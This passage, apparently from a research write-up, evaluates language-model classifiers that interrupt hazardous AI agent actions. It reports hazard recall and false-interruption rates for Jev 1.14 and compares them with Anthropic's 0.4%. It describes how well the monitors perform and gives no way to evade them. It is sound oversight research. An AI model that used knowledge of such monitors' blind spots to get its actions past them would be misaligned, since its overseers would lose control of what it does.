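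Adding examples and counterexamples to each rule helped all 23 models that were still available. With them, Jev 1.14 recognised 98.2% of the hazards, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 12 of 252 harmless actions (4.8%), down from 77. Its median response time was 120 milliseconds. On scenarios that Beno wrote later, it interrupted four of 60 harmless actions, down from 15.

Replacing the command names in the examples with general descriptions barely changed how many hazards the strongest models caught. The models apparently already knew what the commands do and needed to learn what the rule's author counted as a hazard. This fits the finding of Yang and colleagues. The same caution applies, because language models had labelled the actions using the fuller version of the rules, so some of the "errors" under the short version were reasonable readings of an incomplete rule.

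At a false positive rate of 4.8%, a classifier would still interrupt an agent about ten times in 200 harmless actions, compared with less than once at Anthropic's 0.4%. The rate in everyday work is probably lower, because Beno's dataset deliberately includes harmless actions that resemble hazards, such as a trial run of a deletion. However, he had no real users' actions to measure it on.
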